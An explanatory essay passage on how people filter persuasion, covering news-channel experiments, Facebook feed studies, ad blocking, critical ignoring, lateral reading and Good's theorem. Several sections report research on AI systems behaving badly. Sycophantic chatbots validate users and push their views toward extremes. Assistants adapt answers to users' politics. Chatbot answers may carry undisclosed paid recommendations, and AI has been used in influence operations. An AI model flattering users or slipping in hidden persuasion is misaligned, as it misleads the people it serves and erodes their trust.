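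Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the researchers offered 304 of the viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox and left the other 459 to watch what they liked. They used weekly quizzes to check that the first group was watching. Over almost four weeks in September, the paid group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week, which would have earned them roughly $350 each.

The two channels differed as much in the events they covered as in the opinions they gave. Fox concentrated on racial protests and said little about the spread of COVID-19 or the government's mistakes in handling it. CNN reported heavily on both and was sympathetic to voting by mail. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". When viewers chose Fox, they left the channel to decide which facts they would hear.

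After the month, the CNN group was more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They rated Trump and other Republicans lower, and more of them agreed that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. They remained conservative, and their attitudes on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. In the published version, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla stress that the viewers learned a lot and became more moderate on the topics CNN covered. Hearing the other side did not harden their existing views, contrary to what some theories predict.

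The viewers' choice of channel had therefore been protecting their opinions, since when they watched CNN instead, they did not simply reject what they heard. It is less clear whether they needed that protection, because some of what they learned was plain fact, such as how few precautions the Trump campaign was taking at its rallies. But CNN has its own slant, and the experiment could not separate what viewers learned through its reporting from the politics they absorbed.

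Two months after the payments ended, most participants had stopped watching CNN, and their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. They had come to think less of Fox but no better of CNN. The experiment may understate how firmly some viewers stick to their sources, since it included only people who said they were willing to watch a different network for at least an hour a week.

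Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, suggest why such habits last. Using surveys linked to browsing records, they show that people are hostile to the other party's news outlets but rarely visit them. They argue that people judge these outlets by inaccurate stereotypes, and that seeing the actual coverage can improve their opinion. People who filter out these outlets don't see that coverage, so they can't find out that their filter is too strict.

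### Changing the mix on Facebook

A large experiment on Facebook had a different result. Around the 2020 presidential election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to reduce content from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups) by about a third for three months in the feeds of part of a sample of 23,377 users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that these users saw more from people and pages on the other side, but showed no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

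The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Fox viewers watched nearly six hours of political news a week. Political news makes up only a small part of what people see on Facebook, so much of the content that Meta removed was presumably about other things. The Facebook researchers also measured broad attitudes, which did not change much among the Fox viewers either. The Fox viewers' beliefs about the events CNN was reporting changed most.

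This means that someone trying to influence opinion will probably achieve little by adding a few more opposing posts to a feed. A steady supply of unfamiliar facts can do more, and experiments have found that AI persuaders work best when they supply facts. But it took payments of about $15 an hour to get the Fox viewers to give such a supply their attention.

### Avoiding the news altogether

Some people avoid news regardless of its politics. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of respondents said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason was the effect of news on their mood. The survey relies on self-reports, and "sometimes" could mean anything from a week without headlines to switching off one upsetting story. Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), which introduces the next edition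 of the report, also discusses avoidance, along with declining interest and trust in news.

News avoidance blocks political persuasion from all sides, at least when it comes through the news. As a filter, it has a high hit rate and a high false-alarm rate, because it blocks accurate reporting just as well. Many avoiders might accept this, since they want to avoid distress rather than deception.

Persuaders could still reach people who avoid political news through tools those people use for other purposes. In the invented example of Zaller's model, the person who ignored politics received only 10% of campaign messages and accepted 70% of those, or 7% of all the messages. If a chatbot that this person used for recipes and homework delivered half of the messages, and the person remained as easy to convince, they would accept 35% of them all.

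### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a reader sees 100 pairs of articles, one from each side, and reads one article from each pair. The reader picks the article from their own side about two times in three, as in the average laboratory result. If both sides mislead equally often, the reader skips half of the misleading articles and half of the sound ones. The filter's discrimination, d′, is zero, so it avoids deception no better than choosing at random.

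Filtering by agreement does better if the other side is less honest. If 30% of opposing articles are misleading but only 10% of congenial ones, the reader skips 58% of the misleading articles and 48% of the sound ones. But d′ is still only about 0.26, compared with 2 for the moderate filter in the earlier table, because agreement is a weak guide to reliability. If the two rates are swapped, d′ is −0.26, and the reader would do better to choose at random. A later section considers whether it can be rational to ignore people one believes to be unreliable.

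Choosing sources by agreement is therefore a reasonable defense against an open opponent, but it gives voters no protection against someone who tries to sell them a fraudulent investment in the language of their own party, or to push them further in a direction they already lean. Such messages pass the filter because they fit the voters' views, which also gives voters less reason to resist them. AI makes this disguise easy, because a model can write the same appeal in a conservative voice for one reader and a progressive voice for another.

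### Choosing a chatbot that agrees

People can now choose among chatbots as they choose among channels, and they seem to prefer agreement there too. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Some chatbots were sycophantic and validated whatever the person thought, while others challenged the person's view. Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them. Short conversations with these chatbots made people's views more extreme and people more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect, much as CNN did on the Fox viewers.

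Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to avoid biased sources, because the sources that flatter them will seem fair.

People are better at spotting a slant when a chatbot has a fixed political identity. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants checked headlines with chatbots designed to lean left or right, and most correctly recognized which way their chatbot leaned. The chatbot's accuracy depended partly on which websites it was allowed to search, which participants would have had more trouble seeing. The designers had told both chatbots to include at least one fact-checking site where possible, and this helped them reach correct verdicts. A partisan chatbot can be accurate if it draws on good sources,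 so someone who rejects it for its politics would lose a useful fact-checker.

Many users may never have to choose a politically slanted source, because general-purpose assistants adjust to their users' politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with one neutral and two political user personas, which it could recognize from their views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programs. Its later answers tended to match the persona's politics. They used "economy" and "local" more often for Republican-leaning personas, and "democracy" and "global" more often for Democratic-leaning ones. Word counts are a crude measure, since an answer can use a reader's favorite terms and still disagree with the reader.

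*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Its scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking a question. Topics included abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. The assistants responded differently. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, declined to engage with most users but engaged more with conservatives, without shifting its position toward theirs. According to the paper, a system's political alignment can also change from one version to the next.

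Someone whose assistant adapts to them has no rival edition to compare it with, as a newspaper reader does. Two people who use the same assistant may get different answers without knowing it. Sears and Freedman's point also applies here, because people often use whichever assistant came with their phone or job. If it leans toward each user's politics, they will hear mostly agreement without having looked for it.

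## Ignoring, skipping and blocking advertisements

People who choose a website or channel also see paid messages there from advertisers they did not choose. Advertising is a long-running contest between mass persuaders and people who would rather not listen. Audiences defend themselves by ignoring advertisements, skipping them, and installing software that blocks them before they appear.

### Not looking

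Banner advertisements are the rectangular pictures that websites place around or inside their content. Within about four years of the first ones, researchers coined the term "banner blindness" for people's habit of overlooking them. People focus on what they came to do and learn where on a page the advertisements usually sit. They also overlook text-only advertisements. An eye-tracking study, *Text Advertising Blindness*, found that people missed information in these more often on the right of a page than at the top.

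Advertisers responded by moving banners into the middle of articles. In *Does banner advertising still capture attention?*, Simonetti and Bigne tested whether such banners attract attention by placing three between the paragraphs of a sports story and tracking the eyes of 100 people in Spain. Participants first read the story, knowing they would be asked questions about it. Then they saw the same page again and chose one link to click.

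The banners filled 10% of the page's content area. They received 5.5% of viewing time while people were reading, about half the share expected from their size alone, and 11.9% while people were choosing a link.

While reading, 93% of participants looked at all three banners at least briefly, since they had to scroll past them. In surveys a day and a week later, participants recognized two of the three far more often than people had recognized banners in earlier studies. Those who had looked longer did not remember the banners better. Simonetti and Bigne suggest that advertisers benefit at least from mere exposure, people's tendency to like something more because they have come across it before.

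The experiment is weak evidence for that benefit, because it measured recognition, not liking or buying. Participants also saw the page twice and were invited to look around the second time, so they may have remembered the banners from that viewing. They recognized the third banner, for a cleaning robot, no more often than chance.

Some earlier studies found that people hardly remembered advertisements. In one that Simonetti and Bigne cite, people claimed to recognize 20% of the advertisements they had seen and 20% of those they had not, which gives a d′ of zero. In another, with a banner at the top of a search page, they claimed to recognize 23% and 18%, for a d′ of about 0.18. A banner may make a brand more likable even if no one remembers the banner, but these studies did not test for that.

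### Skipping, muting and leaving

To skip an advertisement, a viewer must first notice that it has started. If the skip button appears after five seconds, the advertiser has already had time to show a name or a face. Muting removes the sound but leaves the pictures. Leaving ends the exposure, but the viewer also loses whatever they came for.

Advertisements seem to drive few people away from social media. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users, whose feeds normally contained about one advertisement for every eight pieces of content. A browser extension hid advertisements from some of these users, who saw 82% fewer but spent only 6% more time on the site over six weeks.

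The users whose advertisements were hidden also did not demand more money to give up Facebook for four weeks. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied 53,083 users from a nine-year experiment in which a random group saw no advertisements in their feeds, and likewise found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. A platform can apparently show many more advertisements before it loses much of its audience.

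People who have installed an ad blocker spend 10% to 20% less time on a page when it forces banners on them, according to eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026). eyeo is the German company that makes Adblock Plus.

Video platforms can also remove the skip button, though viewers can still look away. Siddiqui (2026), in *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge*, collected complaints about three advertisements in a row instead of two, interruptions every three or four minutes and unskippable blocks of nearly ten minutes. These complaints don't show how common such formats are.

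Viewers can also pay to avoid advertisements. The company that sells YouTube's advertisements also sells YouTube Premium, which removes most of them for a monthly fee. The service has 150 million subscribers, according to TechRadar's *YouTube Premium hits record 150 million subscribers*.

### How an ad blocker decides

A web page consists of many files. When someone opens a news site, their browser fetches the article from the publisher's server and usually fetches the advertisements from other companies' servers. An ad blocker works on these separate requests:

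1. The browser prepares to request a file, such as a picture, from a particular address.
2. The blocker compares the address with its list of blocking rules.
3. If a rule matches, the blocker cancels the request and the file never arrives. Exception rules let some files through anyway.
4. On the page itself, the blocker hides any remaining advertisements that match its element-hiding rules.

A guide from Adblock Plus includes the example rule `/banner/*/img^`. The asterisk stands for any run of characters, and the caret means the address must end there or continue with a separator such as a slash or question mark. The rule therefore blocks a file at `/banner/summer/img?size=2` but not one at `/banner/summer/imgs`. The blocker applies the rule without examining the picture or its claims.

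Hardly anyone writes such rules for themselves. Most blockers rely on shared lists, and the most popular is EasyList, which began in 2005. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, counted 71,217 rules in it. About 47% blocked requests, 44% hid parts of pages and 9% were exceptions. More than 6,000 people had registered on the list's forum, but five contributors had made 77% of the changes. People who choose to install a blocker therefore depend on the judgment of a few strangers.

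The list of blocking rules needs constant work because advertisers change their addresses. Snyder and colleagues applied it to 10,000 websites every day for over two months and found more than 2,000 cases in which a changed address evaded a rule. About 90% of the rules did nothing useful in ordinary browsing. Maintainers also block some content by mistake, and Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, report that it could stay blocked for weeks or months.

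eyeo estimates that 1.1 billion people used an ad blocker at the end of 2025, or about 30% of internet users. Around 448 million used one on a desktop computer and 629 million on a mobile device. Mobile use had grown 27% since 2023, mostly in poorer countries, where blocking also saves people money on data. eyeo has a commercial interest in a large total, and it counts anyone who has chosen a product with ad blocking among its features. But survey figures in EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking* are similar, with 21% of consumers worldwide using blockers regularly and another 11% now and then.

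### What people gain by seeing fewer advertisements

Ad blockers clearly reduce exposure to ads, but it is harder to say whether they improve people's decisions. For *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, a preliminary draft, Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024) paid some Americans about $20 either to install a blocker for four weeks or to remove the one they had for the same period. Comparison groups carried on as before, and 370 people finished the study.

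Regret about purchases fell by 0.35 standard deviations among people who installed an ad blocker, and satisfaction with purchases fell by 0.37 standard deviations among those who removed one. Neither group's spending changed detectably, so blocking may have improved what people bought without reducing how much they spent.

Both results are uncertain. The margin of error for regret runs from almost zero to 0.69, and the result for satisfaction falls just short of statistical significance. Of the 108 people asked to install a blocker, 31 dropped out, compared with 9 of 113 in the comparison group, so the people who stayed may have been the ones who liked the blocker.

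*The Impact of Ad-blockers on Online Consumer Behavior* (Todri, 2021) followed the browsing and purchases of 92,529 Americans over four years. After people installed a blocker, their online spending fell by 1.45% relative to that of people who did not. They spent less on brands that were new to them and shifted some of that money to brands they already knew. This suggests that advertisements had influenced their purchases, contrary to some advertisers' argument that people who install blockers would have ignored the advertisements anyway.

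Todri estimates that ad blockers reduce online spending by $14.2 billion a year. That figure is probably too high, because it applies an effect measured among Americans to 615 million users around the world, many of whom have less to spend.

The blocker may also have caused false alarms by stopping advertisements for products its users would have been glad to discover. Todri found that people searched less after installing a blocker, so they did not make up for the missing advertisements by looking for new products themselves.

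Other studies reached different conclusions about purchases. In *Does ad blocking have an effect on online shopping?*, Suárez and García-Mariñoso (2021) used a survey of 4,411 internet users in Spain and concluded that blocking increased the number of online purchases. Like Todri, they studied people who had chosen whether to install a blocker, and statistical adjustments may not remove every difference between those who did and those who didn't. In a laboratory experiment with 212 people, reported in *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior*, blocking advertisements matched to a search or page had no significant effect on the prices people paid.

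Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026) plan a larger trial, described in *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, in which 1,200 people will spend three months with no display advertisements, untargeted ones or the usual targeted ones. They will record how often a product search begins with a click on an advertisement, which should help to separate needs that people already had from wants that advertising created.

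Some of the attention that ad blockers save goes to the site's own content. Yan, Miller and Skiera (2020), in *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?*, studied 79,856 registered users of a news website and found that those who adopted a blocker then read 21.5% to 43.3% more articles. However, the publisher lost the advertising revenue that paid for those articles.

### How advertisers fought back

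In 2011, eyeo began to let some advertisements through its own blocker. Its Acceptable Ads program admits those that meet limits on size, placement and animation, and larger advertisers pay a fee to take part. Publishers and advertisers who objected to blocking sued in Germany, but Gamba and colleagues report that the courts upheld both the blocking and the fees.

The program is on by default, and eyeo says that 96% of users leave it on. The company also says that the program has more than 400 million users, over a third of the company's total for ad blocking. uBlock Origin, an independent blocker, has no such program and lets users choose their own filter lists.

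Publishers also learned to detect blockers. A site can plant a decoy that looks like an advertisement and check whether it disappears. Gamba and colleagues report that about 6% to 7% of high-traffic sites used such methods, and that the people who maintain filter lists responded by adding rules against the detection code. In experiments at Forbes, people with blockers used the site less when it refused them entry, especially those who were less loyal. Showing them less intrusive advertisements kept more of the audience, and some people gradually agreed to allow advertisements.

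YouTube can be stricter because viewers have fewer substitutes for it. According to the Swedish site Adblock (2026), YouTube warns that blocking breaks its terms and that it may stop playing videos for people who continue. But in July 2026, the privacy company DuckDuckGo made its browser block YouTube advertisements by default (Hawkins, *DuckDuckGo Will Now Block YouTube Ads By Default*, 2026). The browser uses uBlock Origin's filter lists (Gizchina, *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free*, 2026).

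Google owns YouTube and also controls Chrome, the most important place where ad blockers run. Chrome used to let a blocker inspect each request as it happened and decide how to handle it. Under the new system, Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a limited set of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. Google says this protects users from malicious extensions, but critics suspect it also protects Google's advertising revenue.

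So far the change seems to have done less damage than critics feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared old and new versions of four blockers on 114 websites and found a difference of only 0.04 blocked advertisements per site, which could easily be due to chance. Since most of EasyList's rules went unused, blockers could probably drop many of them and still work almost as well. But the study left out sites that use countermeasures against blockers, where a blocker most needs to adapt quickly. Firefox still supports the old system, so people who want the full version of uBlock Origin can switch browsers.

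Native advertising avoids this technical contest by making paid material look like the articles or posts around it. Simonetti and Bigne cite research in which it outperformed ordinary banners. Readers who have learned to avoid flashing banners at the edge of the page have to notice a small label such as "Sponsored" to recognize a native ad.

Disguise works less well against software if the platform keeps track of which items are paid. Advertisements in a Facebook feed resemble ordinary posts, yet the extension in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment still hid most of them. A paid article that a newspaper publishes from its own server, with only a faint label, is harder for software to detect. Readers who cannot tell such articles from reporting can distrust the whole newspaper, but then they no longer learn from its reporting.

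### When the advertisement is part of the answer

Advertisements have been easy to avoid because they look different from the surrounding content, appear in predictable places and arrive as separate files. People ignore banners by recognizing their appearance and position. Ad blockers rely mostly on the files being separate, which lets them remove advertisements without changing the article.

A sponsored recommendation inside a chatbot's answer has none of these features. It comes from the same server as the rest of the answer, in the same typeface, and possibly in the same sentence as something useful. A blocker that canceled the request would remove the whole answer. Readers can recognize the pitch only by reading it, and by then they have already been exposed to it. They can still stop using the chatbot, but people who tolerate an advertisement for every eight pieces of content on Facebook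 are unlikely to give up a useful assistant over an occasional sponsored sentence.

A filter list can block an advertising company's server without any check on whether a particular advertisement is honest. To remove a paid recommendation from a chatbot's answer, software would have to understand the text well enough to tell it from an honest one. The wording may not be enough, because a chatbot can recommend the same hotel in the same words whether or not the hotel has paid.

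Ignoring, skipping and blocking still work against AI persuasion that arrives separately from what a person is reading or doing. A labeled advertisement beside a chatbot's answer is as easy to ignore or block as any banner. When a campaign's chatbot texts a voter, the message arrives on its own, often from an unknown number, and the voter can delete it unread.

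## Habits of attention and self-control

A voter who deletes a campaign's text message unread ignores it on purpose. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (2022), Anastasia Kozyreva, Sam Wineburg, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig argue that schools should teach people to do this well. They define this skill, critical ignoring, as "choosing what to ignore and where to invest one's limited attentional capacities".

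Schools already teach critical thinking, which involves reading a text closely and weighing its claims. In *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking*, Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) give two reasons why this is not enough online. Nobody has time to weigh everything, and someone who carefully studies a worthless source has already given its makers the attention they wanted.

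Critical ignoring consists of three habits. Self-nudging means removing temptations from one's surroundings, for instance by turning off notifications. Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out who is behind it. The third habit is not answering trolls, people who provoke others online to get attention. The next section discusses whether it can be rational to refuse to hear an argument at all.

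### Limits, blocks and deactivated accounts

A self-nudge works because people make the decision before the temptation arrives. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021) with limits that people set for themselves. The experiment had 1,933 participants, according to a later brief, the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). Some could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone, which they usually could not override right away. Others received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks.

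The limits reduced use substantially, though nobody had to set a strict one. People who were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set one. The payments also continued to have effects after they ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction.

A time limit is not selective about which messages it blocks. If someone cuts an app from 90 minutes a day to 60 and misses a third of everything on it, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 33%, and d′ is zero. The limit may also reduce exposure unevenly. When a feed puts its most engaging posts first, the missing third comes from the bottom, so a persuader whose posts reach the top loses no exposure.

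Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter approach in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. According to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, they asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones but allowed calls and texts. One group used the block for the first two weeks of the trial and the other for the last two. Participants could still go online with a computer.

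Blocking mobile internet improved well-being, mental health and the ability to sustain attention. By the researchers' comparison, the gain in attention was as large as that from being ten years younger. Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% would have done so if the block had no effect and each measure was equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The average changes are better evidence, though even those may partly reflect expectations, because participants knew the study was about smartphone use.

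Deactivating an account shuts out everything on that platform. Nieman Lab's *What’s the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?* (2022) quotes the critical ignoring paper on an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for a month. The participants gained about an hour a day for offline activities and became slightly happier. They knew somewhat less about political news but took part in politics as much as before. Their political views became less polarized, but their feelings toward the other side did not.

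Of these experiments, the one on deactivation comes closest to testing persuasion. Participants' views became less polarized without Facebook, so something there had probably been pushing them apart. But we can't tell whether participants escaped manipulation or merely missed arguments they would have been glad to hear. They also knew less about the news because the filter blocked accurate reporting along with everything else, which is clearly a false alarm.

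The other outcomes, time and well-being, are even less closely related to persuasion. Someone who is happier and concentrates better is not necessarily harder to persuade, and may take in more of the next argument they read. The internet block also allowed text messages, which campaigns were using to start AI conversations with voters in 2026.

### Checking a suspicious page

Lateral reading is more selective because the reader checks whether a source deserves attention. Researchers identified the method by comparing professional fact-checkers with undergraduates at an elite university and historians with doctorates. The students and historians tended to study an unfamiliar site closely. The fact-checkers left it almost immediately, searched for information about its owner, and judged within seconds whether it was trustworthy.

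Suppose a parent looking for advice on sugar finds the website of the International Life Sciences Institute, an example used in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022). The site has a dot-org address and describes the institute as a nonprofit whose mission is to provide science that improves health. Both details might reassure a close reader, even though anyone can pay to register a dot-org address and the description is the institute's own.

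In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education, Wineburg advises spending no more than a minute on such a site. The parent should skip the "About" page, open a new tab and search for the institute's name. Before clicking a result, they should look through the whole list to see who has written about the institute.

The search shows that large food companies back the institute and that it has long been a platform for fighting regulation. The parent might also learn that the candy maker Mars cut ties because it did not want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies" (Education Week, 2023). Coca-Cola left in 2021. The parent now has a good reason to look for advice on sugar elsewhere without reading any of the site's articles, although none of this proves that any particular claim on the site is false.

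The same method can also show that a source is better than it looks. A lesson plan in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) has students examine the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, whose dot-com address, plain design and prominent requests for money might make a close reader suspicious. A search shows that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, rates the foundation as highly cost-effective. Lateral reading can therefore raise hits and reduce false alarms at the same time, which people cannot do just by becoming more suspicious.

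### Teaching people to read laterally

Several trials have tested whether ordinary people can learn the habit. The table lists six of them.

| Trial | Participants | Teaching | Result | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American high schools | 499 | Six lessons | Scores doubled, to half the possible points | None listed |
| American college | 230 | Six class sessions, plus homework | 1.07 of 4 problems checked and judged correctly, against 0.03 for controls | None |
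| Canadian schools | 2,324 | CTRL-F course | Use of lateral reading rose from 11% to 59% | No loss after six weeks |
| German adults | 2,666 | One of two search strategies, or neither | Small gains, some possibly due to chance | No clear difference after two weeks |
| Italian high schools | 1,232 | A 21-minute video | No overall gain | No sign of an effect after one to four weeks |
| Swedish high school | 261 | A half-hour workshop and a discussion | Not tested immediately | No clear gain after three months |

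The high school study by Wineburg and colleagues compared 271 students who took the lessons with 228 who had their usual government class. The gain was moderate, at 0.34 standard deviations.

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, asked students to evaluate four kinds of online content. After a course on lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check it elsewhere, the share who read laterally and reached the right verdict ranged from 14% on a problem about sourcing to 44% on one about fake news. Among controls, it was about 1% or less on every problem. This comparison overstates the gain in accuracy, because controls who judged a page correctly without leaving it did not count as successes. *Lateral reading* (2021) found that in another college course, taught online, the number of students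 reading laterally rose from 3 to 67 out of 87.

The Canadian figures come from *The Evidence* by CIVIX, which runs the course. However, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) also found that students used lateral reading more than control classes with the same teachers (*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*). The 994 students who took a delayed test had kept their gains.

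Shorter lessons have worked less well. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, by Martini, Floris and colleagues, Italian students judged Instagram posts about science. Those who said they had read laterally were more accurate. A teaching video made lateral reading more common, but too few students took it up to raise average accuracy.

The students who had not yet seen a video rejected 77% of the pseudoscientific posts but also 68% of the sound ones, so their ability to tell the two apart was weak (d′ was only about 0.27). They were already very suspicious and needed to get better at recognizing good sources.

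In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg (2025) asked students in Sweden whether they had used tools such as Google or reverse image search during the test. Before the workshop, 12% had, and three months later 13% had, compared with 15% of the control group. The study was smaller than planned and could have missed a modest effect, but a workshop that created a lasting habit should have produced a figure higher than 13%.

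The German trial, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, is the only one of the six with a nationally representative sample of adults. Its control group had also improved two weeks later, perhaps because the first test had taught people what to look for. Lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for specific claims increased trust in trustworthy ones, so people may need both techniques to become more discriminating.

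All these trials measured how well people judge sources or posts when someone asks them to. Students still had this ability six weeks after the Canadian course, but a test cannot show how often they used it at home. The trials did not measure whether trained people are harder to persuade. To find out, researchers could train a random half of a group, let both halves come across persuasive material in their own feeds, and compare their opinions a month later.

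### Not answering trolls

The argument for ignoring trolls is based on how they operate. Science deniers, for example, try to make it look as if there is a debate where none exists, and anyone who argues with them helps them do it. According to one count in the critical ignoring paper, quoted by Nieman Lab, 12 people were behind close to 65% of the anti-vaccine content posted to Facebook and Twitter in February and March 2021.

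This habit works only if nearly everyone adopts it. If 10,000 people see a provocative post and 99% of them ignore it, the troll still gets 100 replies. Proponents of critical ignoring accept that individuals cannot solve the problem alone. They want users to report trolls and platforms to moderate them.

An AI system won't give up out of boredom when people ignore it, and it can supply its own replies, as it did in some of the influence operations that OpenAI caught. But not replying still limits how much it persuades people. In the British experiments described earlier, people who only read an AI's message changed their views about a third less than those who conversed with it. If a campaign's first text only offers to answer questions, people who don't reply avoid nearly all of its effect.

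### Why the habits fail

Someone who spent a minute checking the source of each of 200 posts a day would need 3 hours and 20 minutes. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), a paper for librarians, accepts that lateral reading can work but criticizes it for relying on individual willpower in the moment to overcome habits, biases and algorithms.

People therefore need a rule for deciding what to check. The American college course told students to check anything that provoked a strong emotion. This is sensible advice for content meant to outrage, but AI persuaders are most persuasive when they supply facts and evidence, and students might never check a list of statistics if it doesn't provoke a strong emotion.

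Habits also fade, and drastic changes may be harder to keep up than modest ones. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups felt better, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut back.

The people who take up these habits may not be those who need them most. *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of 11 countries in which only 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received training in using online tools. In the internet-blocking trial, according to Pamela Ferdinand's account, participants who kept the block on for at least 10 days had started with better mental health and attention than the rest. Even in the college course, where homework counted toward the grade, only about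 a third of students attempted all three assignments.

Lateral reading is also only as good as the pages a search turns up. Nygren and colleagues cite research in which people without enough background knowledge searched for evidence and were misled by low-quality sources. AI makes this more likely. A group that wants to look respectable can use it to generate a dozen sites that praise the group, and a reader who finds five of them may mistake them for five independent sources.

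Many searches now also produce an AI-written summary. For a well-known organization such as the International Life Sciences Institute, the summary might mention the food companies immediately and save the parent time. But it can also blend the institute's description of itself with what others have written, so the parent can't tell them apart. The risk is greatest for obscure sources, which few independent people have written about. Someone can also manipulate the sources behind such answers, as a later section explains.

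The college students learned to add "Wikipedia" to their searches, which helps because volunteer editors have already compared sources. Lateral reading is a personal habit, but it relies on a shared filter, since readers look up what fact-checkers, journalists and editors have concluded.

### Reducing exposure without judging messages

A defender of these habits can reply that a filter does not have to judge each message. Leaving a phone in another room, for example, blocks its messages however persuasive they are. *Citizens Versus the Internet* argues that the best response to manipulative design may be to rearrange one's surroundings or restrict certain sources, since detecting and resisting every attempt at influence would take "superhuman ability".

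The formula for mass effect supports this reply, since less exposure means less persuasion even if nobody gets better at spotting manipulation. This assumes that the persuader does not send more messages in response, and that easily swayed people reduce their exposure as much as everyone else.

In addition to reducing exposure, *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends reasoning and lateral reading to counter false information and AI-powered techniques such as targeted political advertising. These habits work well together. Someone who takes news off their phone and reads it at set times from a few chosen sources has to check each source only occasionally, instead of every post. This takes far less effort, but an old check becomes unreliable if the source changes owners or starts publishing something different.

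## When it is rational to refuse to listen

People who practice critical ignoring skip most messages because they lack the time to weigh them all. It is harder to say whether someone with enough time can have good reason to refuse to listen to an argument. A well-known theorem in decision theory seems to imply that they cannot.

### Why free evidence helps an ideal reasoner

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that ideally rational people never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they decide. Such people assign probabilities to the possibilities, revise them by Bayes' rule when they learn something, and choose the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability). Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

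Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and cares only about reaching the right verdict. A free forensic test gives the correct answer for 80% of guilty defendants and 80% of innocent ones. Among 100 such defendants, the results would be:

| Test result | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 14 |
| Negative | 6 | 56 |

Without the test, the judge has to treat all 100 alike. Convicting them all would be right 30 times and acquitting them all would be right 70 times, so she acquits. With the test, she can choose a different verdict for each test result. She convicts those who test positive, which is right 24 times, and acquits those who test negative, which is right 56 times. She now gets 80 verdicts right instead of 70.

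The general proof, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares two sums:

value of deciding now = max over verdicts of (sum over results)

value of deciding after the test = sum over results of (max over verdicts)

The value of waiting for a result can't be smaller than the value of deciding now, because a judge who waits can still pick the same verdict whatever the result. It is larger if some possible result would change her verdict.

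Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Getting the evidence must not use up anything of value. Looking at it must not change the options, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. People must also be certain that they will respond correctly to the evidence, unlike a prisoner who expects his captor to implant a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

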